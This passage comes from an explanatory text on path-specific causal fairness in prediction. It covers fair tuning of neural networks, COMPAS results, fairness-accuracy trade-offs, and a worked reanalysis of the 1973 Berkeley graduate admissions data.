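Here Ŷ₀(z) is the unconstrained prediction for someone with characteristics z, and Θ is the unfair effect in those predictions. D(z) measures how much the unfair effect changes when the predictions for people with characteristics z change, and σ² is the average of D(z)². Constraining the unfair effect to zero raises the mean squared error by Θ²/σ².

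The paper sets the unfair effect to zero or keeps it below a threshold. For a partly fair path, a developer could replace Θ with uΘ, where u is the unjustified share. The added error would then be u²Θ²/σ², so removing 40% of an effect would add only 16% as much error as removing all of it.

The formula makes the largest changes where they most influence the measured effect, which can produce odd results for individuals. In one of the paper's examples, a characteristic x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people with high values mostly belong to the advantaged group. Belonging to that group raises the expected outcome by 0.75. The simplest way to remove the effect is to predict for everyone as if they belonged to the disadvantaged group, but this adds 0.28 to the mean squared error, while the formula adds only 0.10.

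The formula makes the effect zero only on average, and it does so by concentrating the changes on people who are unusual for their group. At x = −2, where only 12% of people belong to the advantaged group, it lowers that group's predictions by 1.12. This is more than the whole effect it is meant to remove, and it leaves them 0.52 below members of the disadvantaged group with the same x. At x = 0, the advantaged group is still 0.22 ahead.

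The paper warns that such a correction will hurt some groups more than others, and suggests considering constraints that hold for people with the same characteristics. This matters even more for a partly fair path, because part of the effect is kept on the grounds that some differences between individuals are deserved. A developer should check who loses the most before using the adjusted predictions.

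The choice of estimator also affects whether a predictor removes the unfair effect. The paper tested four ways of estimating that effect on 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size. When the model of the outcome was wrong, none of them reached the best possible accuracy, but two still removed the unfair effect in large samples because they measured it in the model's predictions. A method that measured the effect in the actual outcomes did not remove it, because the amount it subtracted differed from the effect in the model.

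### Two conditions on slopes

Removing an effect along one path doesn't control the effects along the others, so Edström and colleagues constrain both kinds of path. They use derivatives, or slopes, because a protected attribute such as age has too many values to compare every pair.

Along a not-allowed path, the product of the slopes on its arrows must be zero for everyone, so one flat arrow is enough. Along an allowed path, each arrow in the model must have the same average slope as in the real process. This is the real-world benchmark applied to slopes. If the developer uses the mediators as recorded and generates only the final prediction, the conditions are:

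- Not-allowed direct path from x: ∂Ŷ/∂x = 0
- Allowed path through w: ∂Ŷ/∂w = ∂E[Y | x, w, z]/∂w

Here x is the protected attribute, w is a variable on the allowed path, and z stands for the other inputs. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can meet both conditions if and only if

∂²E[Y | x, w, z] / ∂w∂x = 0

The effect of w (the rating) on the outcome must not depend on x (age), which the paper calls a strong assumption in practice. Suppose a rating point is worth 0.5 promotion points at age 30 and 0.3 at age 50. A model that ignores age must value a point equally at both ages, so it can't match both slopes. If the value of a rating point doesn't depend on age, the expected outcome splits into one part that involves the rating and another that involves age. The developer can then set age to the same value for everyone in the second part and leave the first unchanged.

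### Fair tuning

The method for building such a predictor is called fair tuning. The developer first trains a neural network without any fairness constraint, then makes a copy and adjusts it to minimise

distance from the original predictions + λ_N × (size of the not-allowed slopes) + λ_A × (distance of the allowed slopes from their original values)

The weights λ_N and λ_A set the penalties for violating each condition. The copy starts with the original network's parameters, so at first the only penalty is for the not-allowed slopes.

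Edström and colleagues tested this on two artificial processes in which x directly influences the outcome and also influences w, while z is correlated with x through a hidden factor. The outcome is −x + z + w plus noise in the linear process, and x × z × w plus noise in the multiplicative process. The direct path from x to the outcome is the only one not allowed. They ran 500 replicates at each of six noise levels, with 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases per replicate.

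In the linear process, a predictor can meet both conditions, and raising both weights brought the tuned network closer to meeting them. In the multiplicative process, the effect of w depends on x, so no predictor can meet both. Stronger tuning reduced the not-allowed slope but didn't improve the match on the allowed slopes. Networks that only suppressed the direct path, with no penalty for changing the allowed slopes, predicted poorly there when the suppression was strong.

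The linear process also shows that a suppressed influence can shift to correlated variables. When the researchers penalised only the direct path, the slope on x went from −1 to 0 as intended, but the slopes on w and z fell from 1 to about 0.5 each because the network was using them to recover the information it had lost from x. An ordinary least-squares regression without x gives slopes of 0.4 on w and 0.8 on z. The slope on w changes more because w is more closely correlated with x.

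The same thing can happen with performance ratings. Suppose being a woman directly lowered the firm's past promotion scores by 3 points, in addition to the effect of ratings. If the developer deletes sex from the model, a regression will raise the weight on ratings from 0.5 to 0.56, because a low rating also helps predict that someone is a woman. The effect of the rating path grows from 5 points to 5.6, and men with low ratings lose out as well. Keeping 60% of the inflated effect would leave 3.36 points instead of 3. The developer should therefore estimate the path's effect with sex in the model, and only then decide how much of it to keep.

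### Results on COMPAS

Edström and colleagues also applied fair tuning to the COMPAS data, restricted to black and white defendants. They disallowed the direct paths from race, sex and age to reoffending and allowed every path through prior offences and the degree of the charge. The table gives averages over 1,000 resampled datasets. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Remaining not-allowed slopes | Change in allowed slopes |
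|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fair tuning, λ_N = 10, λ_A = 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fair tuning, λ_N = 10, λ_A = 1 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Direct paths suppressed only, λ_N = 10 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes set to a typical value | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Equal weights gave the best compromise. Suppressing only the direct paths distorted the allowed paths much more and did not improve accuracy. But a good match in the last column also preserves any bias in the arrest records.

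Slopes are less reliable for attributes with only two values. For the equal-weights model, the average slope on race was 0.02, but switching race changed the network's output by 0.08. For sex, the average slope was 0.01 and switching changed the output by 0.11. This can happen because the output can be nearly flat at the attribute's two values, 0 and 1, and still rise between them. Edström and colleagues advise developers who care about the difference between two groups to penalise that difference directly.

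### Why the weights don't measure partial fairness

The weights λ_N and λ_A each apply to paths that somebody has already classed as wholly allowed or wholly not allowed, so a 60:40 ratio between them doesn't represent a path that is 60% justified. In the linear process, one predictor meets both conditions exactly, and it does better under every ratio of weights than predictors that violate them. In the multiplicative process, the ratio does affect the result, but only because the two aims conflict when the variables interact, and a moral judgement about a path shouldn't depend on whether two variables interact.

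To keep 60% of an effect, the developer has to change a target instead of a weight. Training the network to match 60% of the original effect of sex on the rating would produce the 4-point correction. Training it to match 60% of the original slope from rating to promotion score would instead cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.3, which shrinks deserved differences.

The second option is to replace the mediator before predicting the outcome. Edström and colleagues describe a sequential version of their method that does this for not-allowed indirect paths. In their example, they replace w with a prediction of w from z alone. This removes the influence of x, but it also discards everything about a person's w that z doesn't predict. If w is a performance rating, that could include most of the person's actual skill. The corrected mediator described earlier keeps that information, but it requires assuming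 how the bias affected each person.

### The cost in accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy each constraint costs. They start with an unconstrained predictor and remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects one at a time, while requiring the remaining effects to match the real ones. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction error at each step:

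excess loss = error after removing the effect − error before removing it

The excess losses from the steps add up to the total excess loss from removing all three effects. As with the two faults in the rating example, each step's excess loss depends on the order, so Plečko and Bareinboim use Shapley values to average over the six possible orders. They then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by the excess loss to see which constraint reduces the gap most efficiently.

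For a model that predicts American government employees' salaries, removing the indirect effect of gender reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect gave the largest reduction in the gap between groups relative to the accuracy lost. On the COMPAS data, accuracy was measured by AUROC, which reflects how well a model ranks people by risk. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered AUROC by about 12% and the gap by 5%. Removing the spurious effect lowered AUROC by 6% and the gap by 3%, a slightly better ratio. Removing the direct effect made almost no difference to AUROC.

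Removing an indirect effect can increase the loss substantially because of how the predictor removes it. In the paper's linear example, the predictor ignores the mediator altogether, so part of the excess loss is γ²σ_W², where γ is the mediator's weight and σ_W² is its variance among people in the same group. With a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, this part is 25 squared points, and it is unrelated to the gap between groups. A high excess loss may therefore be a reason to correct the mediator rather than leave the effect in place.

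The loss also depends on what the developer compares the predictions with. Edström and colleagues point out that a fair predictor should do worse at reproducing a biased outcome. In the rating example, the correction changes past promotion scores by a mean square of 1, but that change only removes the bias. If the bias was uniform, the corrected scores match bias-free scores exactly, while the model with the reduced weight still has an error of 4.

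### Policies that everyone would reject

A more fundamental objection is that a fair policy may produce worse results for everyone. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* describes a hypothetical college that can admit only a limited share of applicants and wants both graduates and a diverse student body. The paper proves that almost every policy constrained by path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that the college could adopt another policy that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer. In the example, this alternative produces more graduates and more diversity.

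"Almost every" means that a distribution of applicants picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem also assumes that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can disagree only about how much to favour one group over another. The value of admitting an applicant must also vary smoothly enough that no large block of applicants ties.

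A second theorem covers the stricter rule that fairness must hold for each set of applicants with identical records. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and the effect of race through unequal access to test preparation is not allowed. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, the rule requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had as members of the other group. No chance in that average can be higher than theirs, so the average can equal theirs only if every chance in it is just as high. If every score is possible in the counterfactual world, the same argument shows that all applicants must have the same chance, so the college has to admit people by lottery.

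The college can avoid the lottery if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, because it can then satisfy the rule by setting pass marks that differ by that amount. Adding 4 points to every woman's rating and using a single pass mark works the same way, so it avoids the lottery only if the bias was uniform. According to the paper, constant shifts are probably rare. Using blind scores is safer because, under the theorem, decisions can depend on anything that the unfair path doesn't influence.

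The first theorem is harder to avoid, but it covers only policies that remove the whole effect along a chosen path. It applies to a partly fair path once the analyst has separated the bias from the rest. Its wording does not cover a target of 3 points on an undivided path, although there is no obvious reason to expect the best results from such a target either.

One reply is that the theorem assumes decision-makers judge a policy only by its results. Someone who thinks nobody should lose a place because of biased marking may accept slightly fewer graduates to prevent it, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. This reply is more convincing for a policy that modestly reduces the number of graduates than for a lottery, which would also ignore real differences in preparation.

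The better policies may not be available either. The paper shows that any policy these decision-makers couldn't improve on sets a threshold for each group. Setting different thresholds by race uses the protected attribute as openly as adding 4 points to women's ratings does, and could meet the same legal objection. The paper recommends stating preferences such as diversity in the objective and then choosing the policy with the best expected results. A developer who prefers a fairness constraint can still calculate that policy for comparison and report how many graduates or places each group loses under the constraint.

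## A worked assessment: graduate admissions at Berkeley

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed Berkeley's graduate applications for autumn 1973 in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The figures are public, so an assessor can work from the raw counts to a verdict on the department path and needs to assume only the unjustified share.

The university as a whole admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. That was 277 fewer women than if the two rates had been equal. But Bickel and colleagues found only four departments that had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six others had a combined shortfall of 64 men. After allowing for women's tendency to apply to more competitive departments, the university had admitted 60 more women than expected.

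Bickel and colleagues concluded that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields. Some of these women presumably also wanted to study the subjects they applied for, so the causal path through department choice is partly fair.

### The six largest departments

Most later work uses only the six largest departments, labelled A to F. (In this section, A is the name of a department.)

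| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62.1%) | 108 | 89 (82.4%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63.0%) | 25 | 17 (68.0%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (36.9%) | 593 | 202 (34.1%) |
| D | 417 | 138 (33.1%) | 375 | 131 (34.9%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (27.7%) | 393 | 94 (23.9%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (5.9%) | 341 | 24 (7.0%) |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,198 (44.5%) | 1,835 | 557 (30.4%) |

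The totals match those in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, which describes the copy of the data included with the statistical software R. Men's admission rate was about 1.5 times women's. The page describes men as almost twice as likely to be admitted because it compares odds rather than rates.

Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did. The total effect is −14.2 percentage points, and an assessor can split it in two ways:

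- At men's admission rates, applicants with women's spread across departments would have a 30.2% chance of admission. The department path therefore costs women 14.3 points (from 44.5% to 30.2%). Women's actual rate was 30.4%, so the direct effect favours them by 0.1 points. In numbers of people, men's rates would have admitted 555 women, and the departments admitted 557.
- At women's admission rates, applicants with men's spread would have a 51.6% chance. The direct effect then favours women by 7.1 points (from 44.5% to 51.6%), and the department path costs them 21.3 points.

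(These figures come from the unrounded counts, so some differ in the last digit from the result of subtracting the rounded percentages.)

The unfair effect is the direct effect plus u times the path effect. A negative figure means that women lose out.

| Unjustified share, u | Path measured at men's rates | Path measured at women's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +7.1 |
| 0.25 | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | −7.0 | −3.5 |
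| 1 | −14.2 | −14.2 |

The two columns match at u = 1 because the whole gap then counts as unfair, however the assessor splits it. At u = 0.25, the first column shows a disadvantage to women and the second a disadvantage to men. The result becomes a disadvantage to women once u exceeds 0.008 in the first column (0.11 ÷ 14.27) and 0.33 in the second (7.10 ÷ 21.26).

Other weightings give results in between. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) apply the men's and women's admission rates to the department choices of all 4,526 applicants, which gives overall rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The direct effect is +4.3 points before rounding. That leaves −18.4 points for the path, and the verdict changes at a share of 23%.

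### Why department A matters so much

Department A accounts for most of the difference between the two orderings. Its admission rate was 20 points higher for women than for men, and 31% of men but only 6% of women applied there. This gap adds 6.2 points to the direct effect when weighted by men's choices, but only 1.2 when weighted by women's. Without department A, the direct effect would be −1.2 points in the first ordering and +1.2 in the second.

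In all six departments, the sex with fewer applicants had the higher admission rate, although only in department A is the difference too large to put down to chance. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, also found that wherever they detected an advantage for one sex, it was the sex with fewer applicants to that programme. They warned against generalising to other graduate schools, so their finding only weakly supports the idea that being in the minority helped women in department A. If it did help, the advantage would probably shrink if women applied there as often as men, and the 51.6% in the second ordering would be too high.

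The second ordering also depends on very few people. If women had applied in the same proportions as men, about 944 of them would have chosen departments A and B. Only 133 did, and the calculation assumes that the rest would have been admitted at the same rate. Allowing for chance variation in admissions, the direct effect in the second ordering is 7.1 points, plus or minus 4.8. If the total gap stays at 14.2 points, the share at which the verdict changes could be anywhere from about 14% to 46%. In the first ordering, the direct effect is 0.1 points, plus or minus 3.1. The 0.8% share is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the data are consistent with shares of up to about 18%.

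Neither ordering accounts for the limited number of places. Department A admitted 601 people. If women had applied there at the same rate as men, it would have had to admit about 860 people if it accepted women at the men's admission rate, or about 980 if it accepted them at their own. More likely, it would have rejected more people of both sexes. The path effects therefore describe what an average woman would gain if she alone chose departments as a man would. They overstate what women as a group would have gained if all of them had done so.

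Adding the two effects also involves a moral judgement. In the second ordering, department A's preference for women offsets much of the harm from steering, but a woman who was steered to department F and rejected gained nothing from that preference. Bickel and colleagues raised a similar problem about the university as a whole, where strong biases in opposite directions could leave a net bias of zero. An assessor who rejects such offsetting should report the harm from the path separately. With u = 0.25, that harm is 3.6 or 5.3 points, and any share above zero counts against the party responsible.

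### Missing qualifications

All of this assumes the men and women applying to a department were equally well qualified. Bickel and colleagues state this as their first assumption. They considered testing it with exam scores and undergraduate grades, but found the practical difficulties would be enormous.

If the assumption is wrong, department A's preference for women could disappear or reverse. Suppose that only very well-prepared women applied there, while 44% of the men were equally well prepared. If the department admitted 90% of the well-prepared men and 40% of the others, it would admit 62% of men overall, which matches the actual rate. It would then be discriminating against women, because their 82% admission rate would be 8 points lower than that of equally prepared men, even though the overall rates appear to favour women by 20 points.

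An assessor could check this with complete application files, but the Berkeley table gives only sex, department and decision. In *Evaluation Criteria and Women's Attainment of Elite STEM Education*, Yu and Su use the full application records of Taiwan's most prestigious university to study how departments' admission criteria affect women's chances.

### Hidden causes of department choice

The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis because a hidden factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. If applicants from other states favoured certain departments and also had a different chance of admission, comparing men and women within a department could give the wrong answer.

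Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, reanalysed the six departments with this possibility in mind. They allowed any hidden factor to influence both department and decision, but assumed that none linked sex to either. They then tested whether a model in which sex has no direct influence on decisions could have produced the data. For each department, the test adds two numbers:

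- the share of all male applicants whom that department admitted, or the share of all female applicants, whichever is larger
- the corresponding larger share for rejections

A sum above 1 would reveal a direct influence. The highest sum at Berkeley is 0.32, for department C, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from these data.

This result is weak evidence because the test could not have detected discrimination at Berkeley. Department C received 12% of the male applicants and 32% of the female ones. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44. When applicants are spread over several departments, no department's sum can get near 1. The corresponding bounds on the direct effect in department A run from −84 to +80 points, and an assessor would need further assumptions of the kind described earlier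 to narrow them.

### People who never applied

The table also leaves out anyone who was discouraged from applying to graduate school at all. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* explains why this omission matters even for an assessment limited to applicants. The usual models assume that the men who applied would have looked like the women who applied if they had been women. Something like this holds in a randomised trial because chance decides who is in each group. But some of the men who applied to Berkeley might not have applied if they had been women. Without the assumption, path-specific effects at Berkeley may not be identifiable.

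Suppose that 100 strong and 400 weaker graduates of each sex consider applying to a department. All the strong ones apply, as do half of the weaker men and, because of discouragement, only a quarter of the weaker women. The department ignores sex and admits 60% of strong applicants and 15% of weaker ones. It therefore admits 30% of men (90 of 300) and 37.5% of women (75 of 200), so it appears to favour women by 7.5 percentage points. But another 100 weaker women would have applied if they had been men, and 15 of them would have got in. These 100 women are missing from the data, so no value of u can account for their loss.

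The six largest departments received only 35% of the applications, so using them alone adds a further selection. The gap between men's and women's admission rates is 14.2 percentage points in those departments, compared with 9.7 across the university. Freedman and colleagues call the six departments typical of the university, except that the bias looks worse in them.

### Choosing a share for Berkeley

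Under the narrow standard of responsibility, the admissions committees have a share of 0 unless they helped steer women towards crowded departments. Bickel and colleagues' conclusion suggests a substantial share for the education system as a whole, but they didn't measure it.

A UC Berkeley Academic Senate report from around that time on the position of women at the university included a survey of female graduate students about the difficulties they had met. Their answers could help identify unfair practices, but the respondents had all been admitted to a graduate program, so the survey would miss women who were discouraged earlier.

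Science for the People's *Science and the Attack on Women* cites a study in which 42% of girls interested in mathematical or scientific careers said counsellors had discouraged them from taking advanced mathematics. Setting u at 0.42 would be a mistake, because the figure counts girls who were discouraged whether or not it changed what they did, and it leaves out girls who had already lost interest because of earlier discouragement. To set u, we would need to estimate how many women would have applied to departments A and B without the discouragement.

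Without such an estimate, a panel that accepts Bickel and colleagues' explanation might reasonably consider a wide range of shares, such as 0.25 to 0.75. Any share above a third gives a verdict of discrimination against women in both orderings, so panel members who agree that the share is above a third don't have to settle its exact value or the ordering. Sampling error leaves some doubt about shares only slightly above a third.

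### Reporting the result

A sound report begins with the causal graph. For Berkeley, this is the simple admissions graph of sex, department and decision, and the report should add that qualifications, hidden causes of department choice and the decision to apply are missing from it. It can then set out the results for each party under assessment:

| | Admissions committees | Education system, including Berkeley |
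|---|---|---|
| Unjustified share | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Reason for the share | No evidence that the committees influenced where women applied | Schooling and upbringing steered women towards crowded fields, but nobody has measured by how much |
| Unfair effect, path at men's rates | +0.1 | −3.5 to −10.6 |
| Unfair effect, path at women's rates | +7.1 | +1.8 to −8.8 |
| Share at which the verdict changes | 0.8% or 33%, depending on the ordering | 0.8% or 33%, depending on the ordering |
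| Verdict | No unfair effect against women, if applicants of both sexes were equally qualified | Against women for shares above a third; below that, it depends on the ordering |

If a regulator tolerates some unfairness, the report should state the limit and recalculate the share at which the verdict changes. With a limit of 5 points, that share would be 36% in the first ordering and 57% in the second. The report should also give the sampling error and state whether an advantage on one path can offset harm on another.

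Readers should be able to tell whether somebody chose the share to reach a particular result. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but they call for a closer look:

- The share falls just short of the point where the verdict changes. At Berkeley, a share of 0.3 gives +0.7 in the second ordering, whereas 0.35 gives −0.3.
- The report gives only one ordering and doesn't explain the choice. A university defending itself would prefer the second, and a critic would prefer the first.
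- The range of shares stops just before the verdict would change, although the evidence for the range is vague.
- The share is very precise, but the evidence for it measures something else, like the 42% of girls who reported discouragement.
- The assessor left out a department, or merged several, after seeing the results. Dropping department A changes the direct effect in the first ordering from +0.1 to −1.2 points, which gives a verdict against women even at u = 0.
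- The same assessor used a different share for a similar path elsewhere, and the only apparent difference is who paid for the assessment.
- No dated record shows that anyone set the share before calculating the unfair effect.
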